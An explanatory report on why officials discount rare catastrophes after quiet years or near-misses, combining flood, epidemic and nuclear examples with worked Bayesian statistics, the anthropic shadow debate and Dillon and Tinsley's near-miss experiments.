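# Near-misses and uneventful experience as reasons officials discount rare catastrophes

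## The problem: judging a catastrophe that has not happened

Governments have to decide how much to spend, and what to forbid, to guard against disasters that are unlikely in any given year but very destructive if they happen, such as a dam failure, a pandemic, a reactor accident, an accidental nuclear war and, more recently, a catastrophe involving artificial intelligence. The officials who make these decisions hear forecasts from experts. They also have their own years in the job, during which the disaster has usually not happened but may have nearly happened once or twice. Research in psychology, sociology and management suggests that such experience tends to lower concern, sometimes by more than it should. It is hard to tell when the drop is a mistake, because officials will mostly live through the same quiet years whether their forecasters are right or wrong.

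Take a minister who learns on her first day that the river through the capital has a 2% chance each year of flooding the city. She serves ten years and no flood comes. The chance of getting through one year dry was 0.98. If one year's weather has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

If a hundred ministers each served ten years beside a different river like this one, about 82 would leave office without having seen a flood, even though all hundred had been given an accurate forecast. If the minister believed the hydrologists, she should have expected ten years without a flood. Yet by the tenth year, it would be natural for her to feel that they had exaggerated.

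Hydrologists know this misunderstanding well. A flood with a 2% yearly chance is called a 50-year flood, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *Floods* that hydrologists dislike such names because people take them as a timetable, when a 100-year flood can happen two years in a row. According to a companion page, USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. At the minister's 2%, the figure would be 45%, and it would take 35 years for a flood to become more likely than not. Hardly any official holds one post for that long. A minister who served four years would have a 92% chance of never seeing the flood.

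The 2% is invented, but experts do produce forecasts like it. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 and used them to estimate how often very deadly ones occur. Their corrected estimate is that an epidemic that kills at the rate of COVID-19 occurs once in 129 years on average, which is a chance of about 0.8% a year. A health minister facing that risk has a better than 92% chance of a decade without such an epidemic. The average wait for an epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918 to 1920 is currently nearly 900 years, so even a century without one would be unremarkable.

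### Hazard rate, clean record and perceived risk

The yearly chance in these examples is the hazard rate, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. It can change over time. Marani and colleagues found that the yearly chance of an epidemic on the scale of 1918 has varied between 0.11% and 0.89% since 1600, because new epidemics broke out much more often in some periods than in others. Building a town upstream can also change a river's flood hazard rate. Ten quiet years may therefore reflect a hazard rate that no longer applies.

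A clean record is a period without the catastrophe, such as the minister's ten years. It gives some information about the hazard rate, but if the catastrophe is rare, it gives less than most people would guess. A clean record can include near-misses. The river may have stayed a metre below the top of the walls, or it may have reached the top three times.

Perceived risk is how dangerous a situation feels to a person, which can differ from the probability the person would state. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) separate this "felt" risk from calculated statistical risk. They concluded from their experiments that a close call lowers the felt risk without necessarily lowering the calculated one. So in her tenth year the minister might still estimate the probability at 2% but cut the budget for the flood walls anyway. Anyone who wants to know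 whether officials have lost concern should look at what they fund and enforce as well as the numbers they quote.

### Near-misses, false alarms and small accidents

A near-miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster and did not, at least partly by luck. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses a similar definition. Dillon's *Close encounters* gives two examples: a chance pattern of trees that saves a house from a mudslide, and a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. If a flood wall holds because the rain stopped an hour before the peak, that is also a near-miss, and the same rain on another day could flood the city. A wall that holds with a metre to spare against the water its designers planned for is not a near-miss, because it worked as designed.

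Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen point out in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* that near-misses are more often small failures in daily business than the narrow escapes people think of, such as a firefighter leaving a building moments before it collapses. These small failures do no immediate harm, and hardly anyone remarks on them. They matter because, as Catherine Tinsley observes elsewhere, near-misses precede many and perhaps most man-made disasters.

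A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event it announced, which is roughly the definition in *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note on public warnings. The note reserves "near miss" for harmful events that nearly happened without any warning. This report also includes events that were warned of, such as a hurricane that turns away from a city after three days of warnings. One event can be both a false alarm and a near-miss, because the first term describes what became of a warning and the second describes how much danger there was. Hurricane Bertha was both for the South Carolinians who evacuated in 1996, since it spared their state and struck North Carolina. A faulty siren on a clear day is only a false alarm. A radar fault that shows missiles in flight is a false alarm about an attack and possibly also a near-miss, since retaliating by mistake would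 have started a war.

According to Mackie, the public confuses near-misses with false alarms, and someone who does so will conclude that the forecasters were wrong. Mackie argues that a properly worded warning does not promise that the event will happen, so the warning is not wrong if it doesn't, just as fire insurance is not a mistake if the house never burns down. False alarms also do not always make people distrust later warnings. When Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later in 1996, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect among South Carolinians. By Dillon's account they did not find one, as the needless evacuation for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran. Mackie adds that people usually keep responding to warnings after a single false alarm if they understand why it happened, though long runs of false alarms do more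 damage.

An accident with small losses differs from a near-miss in that it harms someone or something. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes this distinction in its seven-level scale for nuclear events. Its publication *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* places the 1989 fire at the Vandellós power station in Spain, which disabled safety systems, at level 3, as a "near accident". It places the 1999 accident at Tokaimura in Japan, where workers received fatal doses of radiation, at level 4, as an accident with local consequences. When safeguards fail but no harm results, the criteria allow a rating no higher than level 3, however large the accident might have been. This rule is sensible for telling the public how bad an event was, but it is a poor guide to how bad the next one could be. An official who read only the levels would rank a reactor with no safeguards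 left below a local accident that killed one worker.

Small accidents also leave less room for interpretation than near-misses. A death or a ruined fuel channel proves that such an accident can happen. In a near-miss, nobody observes the "real chance" in the definition, and people can disagree in good faith about how large it was. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, gives the example of a tank that has almost exploded hundreds of times. A safety engineer who knows roughly how many such incidents occur for each real explosion will treat a rise in their number as a warning. A worker who does not know that ratio can reasonably treat each harmless incident as a little more evidence that the tank is sound and that the near-misses were never very near. Whether the worker is right depends on how the tank is built, which nobody can determine from a count of incidents alone.

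### Three ways in which experience lowers concern

Experience can make people less worried about a catastrophe in three ways, and researchers in different fields have mostly studied each one separately.

One mistake is to take a close call as reassurance. In Dillon's example, trees saved a homeowner's house from a mudslide. The homeowner can conclude that the hillside nearly destroyed the house or that the house stands in a safe spot, and both conclusions fit what the homeowner saw. Dillon reports that people who see such an event as a disaster avoided are less likely to prepare for the next one than people who see it as a disaster that almost happened.

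Another is underweighting, which means giving a rare outcome less influence on a choice than its probability warrants. This can happen without a close call or any other event. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, describe a doctor and a parent who disagree about a childhood vaccine. Both can look up that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it, but the doctor has also seen years of patients, nearly all of whom were fine. A doctor who has given 2,000 of these vaccinations has about an 87% chance of never having met a case, so the risk of seizure will probably weigh less with the doctor than with the parent. The doctor's calm does no harm if the vaccine is worth having, but someone who has never lost a hard drive, and so never backs one up, may eventually lose their files. Hertwig and colleagues measure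 this weight from people's choices, not their probability estimates, so a person can underweight an outcome even if they know its probability.

The remaining route is getting used to warning signs. The signs keep appearing, and people stop seeing them as warnings. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) compares this to driving, where habits come to seem right simply because they have never led to a crash. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) describes a hospital where someone had set the operating-room alarms to stay silent indefinitely, possibly because the beeping annoyed the staff. During one operation, the anesthesiologist switched off the ventilator so that the surgeon could take an x-ray. The pause was meant to last a few seconds, but the ventilator stayed off. No alarm sounded, and the patient never recovered. The sociologist Diane Vaughan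 named this process the normalization of deviance after studying the space shuttle Challenger. Its managers had come to accept a known fault in the seals because "the shuttle kept returning", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

Real cases often combine near-misses with uneventful experience. Sandman notes that every nurse has at some point broken an infection-control rule without anyone falling ill, and that many conclude infection control is forgiving. Each lapse is a small near-miss, the nurse has not seen the rare case in which someone falls ill, and breaking the rule becomes ordinary. In 2014 two nurses in Dallas caught Ebola from a patient, and Sandman suggests that habits formed around milder germs may become deadly with a more dangerous one.

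Distinguishing the routes is still useful because they call for different evidence and probably different remedies. A frank account of how close a flood came might correct an official who misread the near-miss, but it would not help a minister who has never had a close call and has simply stopped thinking about floods. Restating the probability to one person is unlikely to change an agency whose whole staff learned from their predecessors to apply the rules loosely.

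### Officials, and the people in the experiments

The officials in question are the agency managers, regulators, ministers, legislators, and leaders of intelligence and defence bodies whose judgement of a danger affects what the state does about it. *How Responsive are Political Elites*, a political science meta-analysis of experiments on public officials, uses an equally broad definition, which covers elected politicians, appointees and civil servants at every level, from members of Congress to municipal bureaucrats. An inspector may see small faults every week, whereas a minister depends on what subordinates pass on. The most senior officials may well have the least eventful experience, since reports of weaknesses in a system often grow milder as they move up the chain of command, as Banja observes.

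Few of the experiments on near-misses and rare events tested people comparable to a minister or a head of intelligence. Hertwig and colleagues recruited 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa. Dillon and Tinsley tested students as well as NASA employees and contractors, who are a closer match, but working for a government agency is very different from running one. Applying the results to senior officials therefore requires justification.

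Tinsley and colleagues found the same pattern of responses to near-misses in groups with very different levels of expertise in hazards, so expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Broader evidence comes from the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who collected experiments that researchers had run in parallel on political elites and ordinary citizens. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that the two groups responded in detectably different ways in only 19 of 162 comparisons.

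That number is weaker support than it appears. If an experiment affected neither the elites nor the citizens, the two groups will look alike even if they differ, and Guntermann and Lenz caution that firm conclusions may require more experiments in which the treatment demonstrably had an effect. Training might also matter. Sandman believes that safety professionals are almost alone in seeing near-misses as warnings before any accident has happened, which would make an experienced regulator harder to reassure than a student. He offers an explanation for the difference but had found no study that tested it. The NASA participants give some reason not to count on this. Like the students, they rated a manager whose project had escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose project had simply succeeded.

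Officials also decide with input from others. A minister's advisers, cabinet and written forecasts might correct a false sense of safety, or they might reflect it. Dillon describes a group in which some members remember a near-miss as proof of safety and others remember it as a warning, and leaves open which view would prevail.

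## What a record without disasters can and cannot show

Ten years without a flood is some evidence that a river is safe, so a minister can reasonably worry a little less afterwards, but she would be wrong to let her worry fall further than the evidence warrants.

### The largest hazard that fits a clean record

Suppose first that the minister has no forecast and knows only that n years have passed without a flood. If the hazard rate is p in every year and the years are independent of each other, the chance of n clean years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the luckier the city must have been. Statisticians commonly rule out any p that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest p left standing is the 95% upper bound, which solves

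(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so that p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound for ten years is about 26%, so the minister cannot use her record alone to rule out a hazard thirteen times as high as the hydrologists' 2%.

When n is large, the bound is approximately 3/n. This is because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three", which they took from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations. A surgeon who has lost none of 50 patients can rule out only a death rate above 6%. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for n above 30. For a record of ten years, it gives a bound of 30% instead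 of 26%.

By the same formula, it would take 149 years without a disaster to bring the upper bound down to 2%. No official serves that long, so a disaster-free term in office cannot disprove a 2% forecast.

An upper bound is a poor estimate, though. If a ministry has 20 similar dams, none of which has failed in ten years, and its engineers assign each dam the bound of 26%, they will expect about five failures next year. That is absurd after 200 dam-years without one. Applying the formula to all 200 dam-years together gives a bound of 1.5% per dam a year, or about one failure every three years across all 20 dams. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises a similar objection to the rule of three, that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that choosing the 95% bound to be conservative may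 backfire when the bound is used in a decision. For example, a ministry that expected five dam failures a year would probably divert money to its dams from a more dangerous hazard.

### Revising a forecast after quiet years

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being candid instead of conservative. This means starting from what one already knows about the hazard, even if the event has never happened, and revising that view as the record grows. The standard method is Bayes' rule, in which one multiplies the belief in each hypothesis by the probability of the record if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

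Say the minister has two advisers. One accepts the hydrologists' 2%, and the other thinks that a new channel upstream has made a flood impossible. She gives each of them a 50% chance of being right. After ten dry years the sums are:

2% hazard: 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41

No hazard: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50

Rescaled to sum to 100%, these come to about 45% and 55%. Ten dry years in office have lowered the probability she should give to the 2% hazard by five percentage points, and the hazard she should expect has fallen from 1.0% to 0.9%. It would take 109 dry years in total for the probability of the 2% hazard to fall to 10%.

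She learns so little because both advisers thought ten dry years were likely. If the first adviser had put the hazard at 20%, ten dry years would have had only an 11% chance under that estimate, and her confidence in it would have dropped from 50% to about 10%. A quiet decade is therefore much stronger evidence against frequent disasters than against rare ones.

Most forecasts leave open more than two possibilities. To allow for any hazard rate at all, risk analysts often assume that disasters arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process) and describe their beliefs about the rate with a gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b). The mean of this distribution is a/b, and it is roughly the belief of someone who has watched for b years and seen a disasters. If k disasters occur over the next t years, the revised belief is Gamma(a + k, b + t), with a mean of

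(a + k) / (b + t)

With a clean record k is zero, so the estimate falls from a/b to a/(b + t). How far it falls depends on b, which represents how much evidence lay behind the forecast. Three forecasts can all start at 2% and end in different places after ten clean years:

| Prior belief | Roughly what it rests on | Estimate before | Estimate after ten clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(10, 500) | Five centuries of records | 2% | 1.96% |
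| Gamma(1, 50) | Fifty years of records | 2% | 1.67% |
| Gamma(0.1, 5) | Little more than a guess | 2% | 0.67% |

A minister who cuts her estimate of the risk by two-thirds after a quiet decade might be reasoning well if the original forecast was a guess, but she would be badly wrong if it came from centuries of flood records. Marani and colleagues based their epidemic estimates on 395 epidemics, so a health minister should hardly change them after ten uneventful years.

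Several starting beliefs, or priors, are meant to assume nothing about the hazard, but they give different estimates. After ten years without a disaster, a uniform prior, which treats every yearly probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives an estimate of 8.3%. The Jeffreys prior, also a standard choice, gives 4.5%. Haldane's prior returns the observed frequency, which is zero, so an official who reasons that way concludes that whatever has not happened cannot happen. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* counts such disagreements as a reason to use real information about the hazard, even when it is rough.

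### When the hazard is rising

Everything so far assumes that the hazard rate was the same every year. If the rate has a trend, a clean record can be nearly worthless as evidence. Rates with a trend need separate treatment, and *Bayesian Inference for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Kelly and Smith, 2011), a guidebook for risk analysts, gives them their own chapter.

Suppose the hazard doubles every year, from about 0.01% in the first year to 5% in the tenth. An official looking back at the end of the ninth year would have about a 95% chance of seeing a clean record, and could easily take it for a sign that the danger was small. If the doubling continued, the hazard over the next four years would be 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and the chance of getting through all four without a disaster would be about 41%.

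When a hazard doubles every year, each year's hazard is about equal to the sum of all the earlier ones. The nine clean years are therefore about as much evidence of safety as one clean year at the current level. Even if the hazard were on course to reach 100% in the tenth year, there would have been a 29% chance of no disaster in the first nine. By the usual 5% standard, the official could not rule out any level of hazard for the tenth year, however high.

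A clean record cannot show whether the hazard is doubling. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as surveys of what people are building upstream or, with a technology like AI, tests of what the newest systems can do. Assuming a constant hazard can also overstate the present danger. If engineers have been strengthening the flood walls for years, the hazard was greater early in the record than it is now, so the lack of disasters is stronger evidence of present safety than the formula for a constant hazard implies.

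### Near-misses as evidence

Many records without disasters contain near-misses, and it is not obvious whether these should raise or lower an estimate of the risk. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes near-misses as parts of an accident that can be observed without the whole accident happening. It recommends studying each part separately, because the parts occur more often than whole accidents and so provide more data.

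In the simplest version there are two parts. An initiating event starts the trouble, such as a river rising high enough to reach the walls, and a barrier may stop it, such as the walls themselves. The yearly risk is then

initiating-event rate × barrier-failure probability

The minister learns about both factors from a near-miss, with opposite implications for the risk. High water may come more often than she thought, but since the walls held, they may also be stronger than she thought.

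To see which effect is larger, suppose her belief about the yearly rate of high water is Gamma(1, 10), with a mean of one event in ten years. Suppose her belief about the chance that the walls fail in high water is Beta(1, 9), which is roughly what someone would believe after seeing walls fail once in ten trials. The beta distribution describes beliefs about a probability, as the gamma does for a rate. Her expected risk is 10% of 10%, or 1.0% a year. Over the next year, high water comes once and the walls hold. Her belief about the rate becomes Gamma(2, 11), with a mean of 18.2%, and her belief about the walls becomes Beta(1, 10), with a mean of 9.1%. Her expected risk rises to about 1.65% a year, so the near-miss should make her more worried.

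The answer changes if she already knew one of the factors. Suppose she knew from a long series of river measurements that high water comes one year in ten. Seeing it again would not change her estimate of that rate. She would learn only that the walls had held, which lowers the risk to about 0.9%. If she instead knew that the walls fail one time in ten, she would learn only that high water had come, which raises the risk to about 1.8%. The table shows her expected risk after each kind of year.

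| What happened that year | Unsure of both factors | Sure that the rate is 10% | Sure that the walls fail 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high water | 0.91% | 1.0% | 0.91% |
| High water, walls hold | 1.65% | 0.91% | 1.82% |
| High water, walls fail | 3.31% | 1.82% | 1.82% |

These differences explain the disagreement over Sandman's tank that keeps almost exploding. The safety engineer is like someone who is sure about the walls, so each additional close call can only be bad news. The worker is sure only that close calls are common, so each harmless one is mildly good news. Both reason reasonably well from what they know, but the engineer's knowledge is more useful.

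Repeated near-misses can raise an estimate of risk for years before they lower it. If the minister starts unsure how often high water comes and how reliably the walls hold, and the walls stop exactly one high-water event every year, her estimate should climb for about eight years, to a peak of 2.8%, and then decline as evidence for the walls accumulates. It takes 80 years to return to the 1.0% where she started. An official who feels safer after the third or fourth near-miss is therefore probably decades too early, unless they already knew how often such events occur.

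Grilo (2024), in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, argues for reassurance by comparing two hypotheses, that each high-risk year has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe or that each has a 5% chance. If 20 such years have passed harmlessly, that history is about 375,000 times as likely under the 5% hypothesis as under the 50% one. The arithmetic is right, but it covers only how dangerous another high-risk year would be, and leaves out how often such years come. Someone who had expected two of them and counted 20 would have learned that they come ten times as often as expected, and would need to include that in their estimate of the overall risk.

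To estimate how often barriers fail, analysts need to count the near-misses that led to nothing as well as those that preceded an accident. The National Academy of Engineering notes that near-misses preceded the Concorde crash, the Paddington train crash in London and an explosion at a Morton Salt chemical plant. These cases are less informative than they look, because investigators search for earlier close calls after an accident but seldom search as hard where nothing went wrong. The academy also warns that hindsight makes people believe an accident should have seemed likely all along. Complete counts come from near-miss reporting systems, and the academy cites work by the risk analysts Bier and Mosleh (1990) among its examples of such systems.

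A near-miss can also expose a mistake in how analysts calculated the risk. Suppose the city has two walls, one behind the other, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both walls will fail only one time in a hundred. But if the same soaked ground weakens both, they could fail together close to one time in ten. The academy points out that when two faults are connected in this way, near-misses involving both will occur more often than the analysts' model predicts, so analysts can notice the error before an accident. A single near-miss might then justify a much larger increase in the estimated risk than any in the table, because the old estimate wrongly assumed that the failures were independent.

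### Why a lucky rescue is worth less

These calculations assume that the barrier will still be there next time. The definition of a near-miss also includes luck, which should be treated differently. In the minister's example, the river runs high one year in ten and the walls fail one time in ten. If there is also a known 50% chance that the storm ends early and spares the city even when the walls fail, the risk of disaster starts at 0.5% a year.

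The streets can stay dry in two different years that should move the minister's estimate of the risk in opposite directions. In one year, high water comes and the walls hold. If she already knew the rate of high water, her estimate should fall by a tenth, to about 0.45%. In the other, high water comes and the walls give way, but the rain stops before the streets flood. Her estimate should nearly double, to about 0.9%, because she has now seen a wall fail. The early end to the rain should not lower it, because she already knew that half of all storms end early and this storm has no effect on the next.

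People are less free to interpret a near-miss as they please if they ask what prevented the disaster and whether it will be there next time. In one of Dillon's two examples, a hurricane happens to weaken, which does nothing to weaken the next one. In the other, trees that were there by chance save a house. They might save it again if they are still standing, which the homeowner could check.

A near-miss can reasonably reassure an official who already knew roughly how often trouble starts, if a barrier prevented the disaster and has not weakened since. Someone who does not know why no disaster occurred should assume that luck was at least part of the reason.

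### When prevention removes the evidence for itself

A clean record may also result from the precautions that an official is now thinking of cutting. Sandman compares people's experience of safety rules to the old joke about snapping one's fingers to keep away the elephants. Most people have never had a serious accident, so the precautions look to them like finger-snapping in a place with no elephants, even though effective precautions would produce the same accident-free experience.

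Suppose again that high water reaches the city's walls one year in ten and that the walls hold nine times out of ten. The city then has a 1% risk of flooding each year and a 90% chance of ten dry years in a row. Without the walls, it would flood one year in ten. A minister can reasonably cite ten dry years as evidence that the city is fairly safe with its walls. But those years aren't evidence that it would be safe without them, which she would need to justify cutting the maintenance budget.

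The best-known dispute of this kind is about the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily in the late 1990s to find and rewrite the code, and few serious failures occurred when the date arrived. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, while others concluded that the danger had been a myth.

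The quiet New Year in 2000 was weak evidence about whether the computer repairs had been needed. Suppose someone thought two views equally likely. The first was that unrepaired computers had a 50% chance of causing a widespread breakdown, and that the repairs removed 95% of that risk. The second was that a widespread breakdown was never possible. After the repairs, the chance of a quiet New Year was 97.5% under the first view and 100% under the second. Seeing nothing happen should therefore have lowered this person's confidence in the first view from 50% to a little over 49%.

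Places that made fewer repairs would provide better evidence. Sceptics pointed out that some countries had done much less and had not suffered much more. This argument deserves some weight, though those countries may have depended less on computers or used software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. The repair work also produced evidence, because programmers who found a fault and ran the program with the date set forward could see what it would have done. An official who wants to know whether a precaution is still necessary can often arrange a similar test, and will learn more from it than from several more years without a disaster.

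### Catastrophes that leave no observers

The most extreme case of missing evidence is a catastrophe that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to find it in the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate the risk of asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes from past frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the risk of the worst ones. The "shadow" is the set of histories that no one could have survived to observe.

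Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had earlier set out the argument with a small model. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some past period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Ćirković's example uses P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. It is easiest to follow with 1,000 Earths. The catastrophe strikes 500 of them and 50 of those survive, as do the 500 that it missed. Of the 550 planets with anyone left to look, only 50 have a catastrophe in their past, which is one in eleven. The true chance was one in two, or 5.5 times as high. In general the ratio is

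(1 − P + PQ) / Q

which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If a catastrophe always kills everyone, survivors will find none in their past however common it is, and Ćirković concludes that their history is useless for predicting it.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, apply similar reasoning to events that would destroy the planet. They argue that the Earth's long survival does not show that such events are rare, because observers can only exist where none has happened. They instead use the Earth's formation date. If these events were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe was likely, but the Earth formed fairly late. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that the rate is at most one such catastrophe per billion years.

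Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that the problem rests on an error. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had other evidence. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth with supervolcanoes, and Jill, who lives on a Mars without them and studies Earth's history from there. Jill would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she could have observed any outcome there. If she learns that Earth has gone a very long time without a fatal eruption, she can clearly take this as a sign that such eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about Earth. According to Thomas, knowing that he is Jack and not Jill gives him no reason to estimate the risk differently.

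Thomas argues that the factor of 5.5 is correct for someone who takes survival for granted and forgets that survival was itself evidence. The numbers in Ćirković's example can be used to check this. Suppose that Jack's people have lived through eleven periods and find one eruption, which they survived. Jack knows that nine eruptions in ten are fatal, and he is deciding whether the true chance of an eruption in any period is one in two or one in eleven. Surviving eleven periods is about 281 times as likely at the lower rate. Given that they survived, finding exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect emphasised in the shadow argument. Taken together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The lower rate is also the frequency Jack observed, so in this case the simple method was right.

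*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, had reached much the same conclusion, though its author thought there was a high chance of having missed something, because so many smart people accept the original argument. Thomas concedes that one step is open to dispute. The number of people who ever live depends on whether a fatal eruption occurs, and some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world treat being a particular person as evidence about how many people there are. On such a theory, Jack and Jill might both have to assign probabilities that differ from the known chances. Thomas thinks that ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on settling which of those theories is right. This seems right, since otherwise nobody could estimate the bias of a coin without first asking how many people the result might affect.

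If Thomas is correct, the ordinary methods apply even to events that would end the world. Thomas uses the age of the universe as the length of the record without a disaster and finds, with 95% confidence, that the average wait for the kind of event Tegmark and Bostrom studied is at least 4.5 billion years. This is essentially the rule of three, since 13.7 billion divided by three is about 4.6 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom's more elaborate method gives a weaker limit of 2.5 billion years at the same confidence level.

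The objection does not apply to a record that someone chose because it was clean. Thomas's example is a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. It would be different if the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100. If a dam company shows an official its oldest dams, the official is in the same position as the researcher with the centenarians, and should ask how many dams the company built in those years and what happened to the others.

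The long survival of the species is also no guide to a new danger. Humanity has survived some 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes, but its record with nuclear weapons since the bombing of Nagasaki covers only about 80 years. If the annual hazard of nuclear war has been constant over that time, its 95% upper bound is about 3.7%. At that rate, a nuclear war within the next 20 years would be slightly more likely than not.

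## How people read near-misses

To draw the right lesson from a near-miss, a minister should ask what prevented the disaster and whether the same thing would prevent it next time. Most of the evidence on what people actually do comes from experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University and a few colleagues. In a typical experiment, all participants read about the same hazard, but some also read that it nearly caused a disaster in the past and that only chance prevented it. Those participants tend to take more risks than the rest.

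### Rating a lucky manager

Dillon and Tinsley first asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager in a story, which *How to Avoid Catastrophe* describes. The manager, Chris, is short of time before the launch of an unmanned spacecraft, so he skips the peer review and the investigation of a possible design flaw. In one ending, the craft works. In another, the flaw causes trouble soon after launch, but the sun happens to be in a position that lets the craft keep sending data. In the third, the flaw causes the same trouble, but the sun is in the wrong place and the craft is lost.

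Each participant read one ending. Those who read the near-miss ending rated Chris about as highly as those who read the success, and both groups rated him significantly higher than those who read the failure did.

This pattern is hard to defend. If people should judge Chris only by what he knew at the time, he deserves the same rating in all three cases, because he made the same decisions with the same information. If they should also consider what was learned from the flight, he deserves the same rating for the near-miss as for the failure, because both flights showed that the flaw was real and that he should have looked into it. Those two flights differed only in where the sun was. The participants instead rated the near-miss like the success, as if only losing the spacecraft could count against a manager.

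Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with a story about a doctor who goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. People thought better of the decision if they read that the patient had survived. The effect also appears in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, and it appeared again when the researchers repeated the question in a later round.

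Dillon and Tinsley see the ratings as a missed chance for the manager and the organization to learn. The effect could also shape careers in government. If ministers and legislators judge agency heads this way, an agency head who skips safety reviews will usually look as good as one who insists on them, until there is a disaster.

### Taking risks after a close call

In the next set of studies, participants decided for themselves how much risk to take with a Mars rover. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only one group an additional paragraph about near-misses. In a version for students, participants could earn payoffs. They entered the rover's operations day by day and could call up estimates of the damage to its wheels.

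People with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option. They also felt safer, although they did not necessarily estimate a lower probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suspect that the feeling comes from associations and the estimate from following rules. Several storms that did the rover no damage would weaken the association between storms and damage but would not change the probability calculation.

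The participants had just read data on failures, and the easiest way to answer a question about probability is to repeat the figure on the page. Some may have done so even if they thought the rover was tougher than the data implied. The unchanged probabilities are therefore only moderate evidence that beliefs stayed the same.

The near-miss group's riskier choices also don't prove that it was reckless, since the other group may have been too cautious. But if the extra paragraph gave no good reason to choose differently, at least one group chose badly.

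Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, studied the question with houses instead of spacecraft. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 people imagined that they had just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to buy flood insurance. One group knew nothing about past storms, another learned of a near-miss the year before, and a third learned of near-misses in the past three seasons. People with near-miss information were less likely to buy insurance.

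A press release on Newswise says that experts in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same mistake as the general public. The paper's own summary describes these participants only as people with "specific interests in risk and natural disasters". People with such interests aren't necessarily experts, so the NASA employees and contractors are probably better evidence that professional experience does little to prevent this mistake.

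In a second study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and Dillon and colleagues varied how likely the storm was to cause damage. Near-miss information still had a strong effect, and an accurate probability did not stop participants from being reassured by earlier luck. Officials usually get a probability in their briefings too, but there is no obvious reason why it would work better on them.

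### Disasters avoided and disasters that almost happened

How people read a near-miss depends largely on how it is described. Tinsley and colleagues compared two kinds of account in three settings: evacuation before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People understand a resilient near-miss as a disaster that was avoided, which makes the system look safe, and a vulnerable near-miss as a disaster that almost happened, which makes it look unsafe. Chance prevents the disaster in both, but the vulnerable account draws attention to harm.

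A homeowner who hears only that a hurricane passed over a street and left every house standing will probably feel safer. If the homeowner also hears that a falling tree flattened the car next door ten minutes after the neighbour got out of it, the same storm seems much more dangerous. In the experiments, people were more willing to take precautions if they saw the near-miss as a disaster that almost happened.

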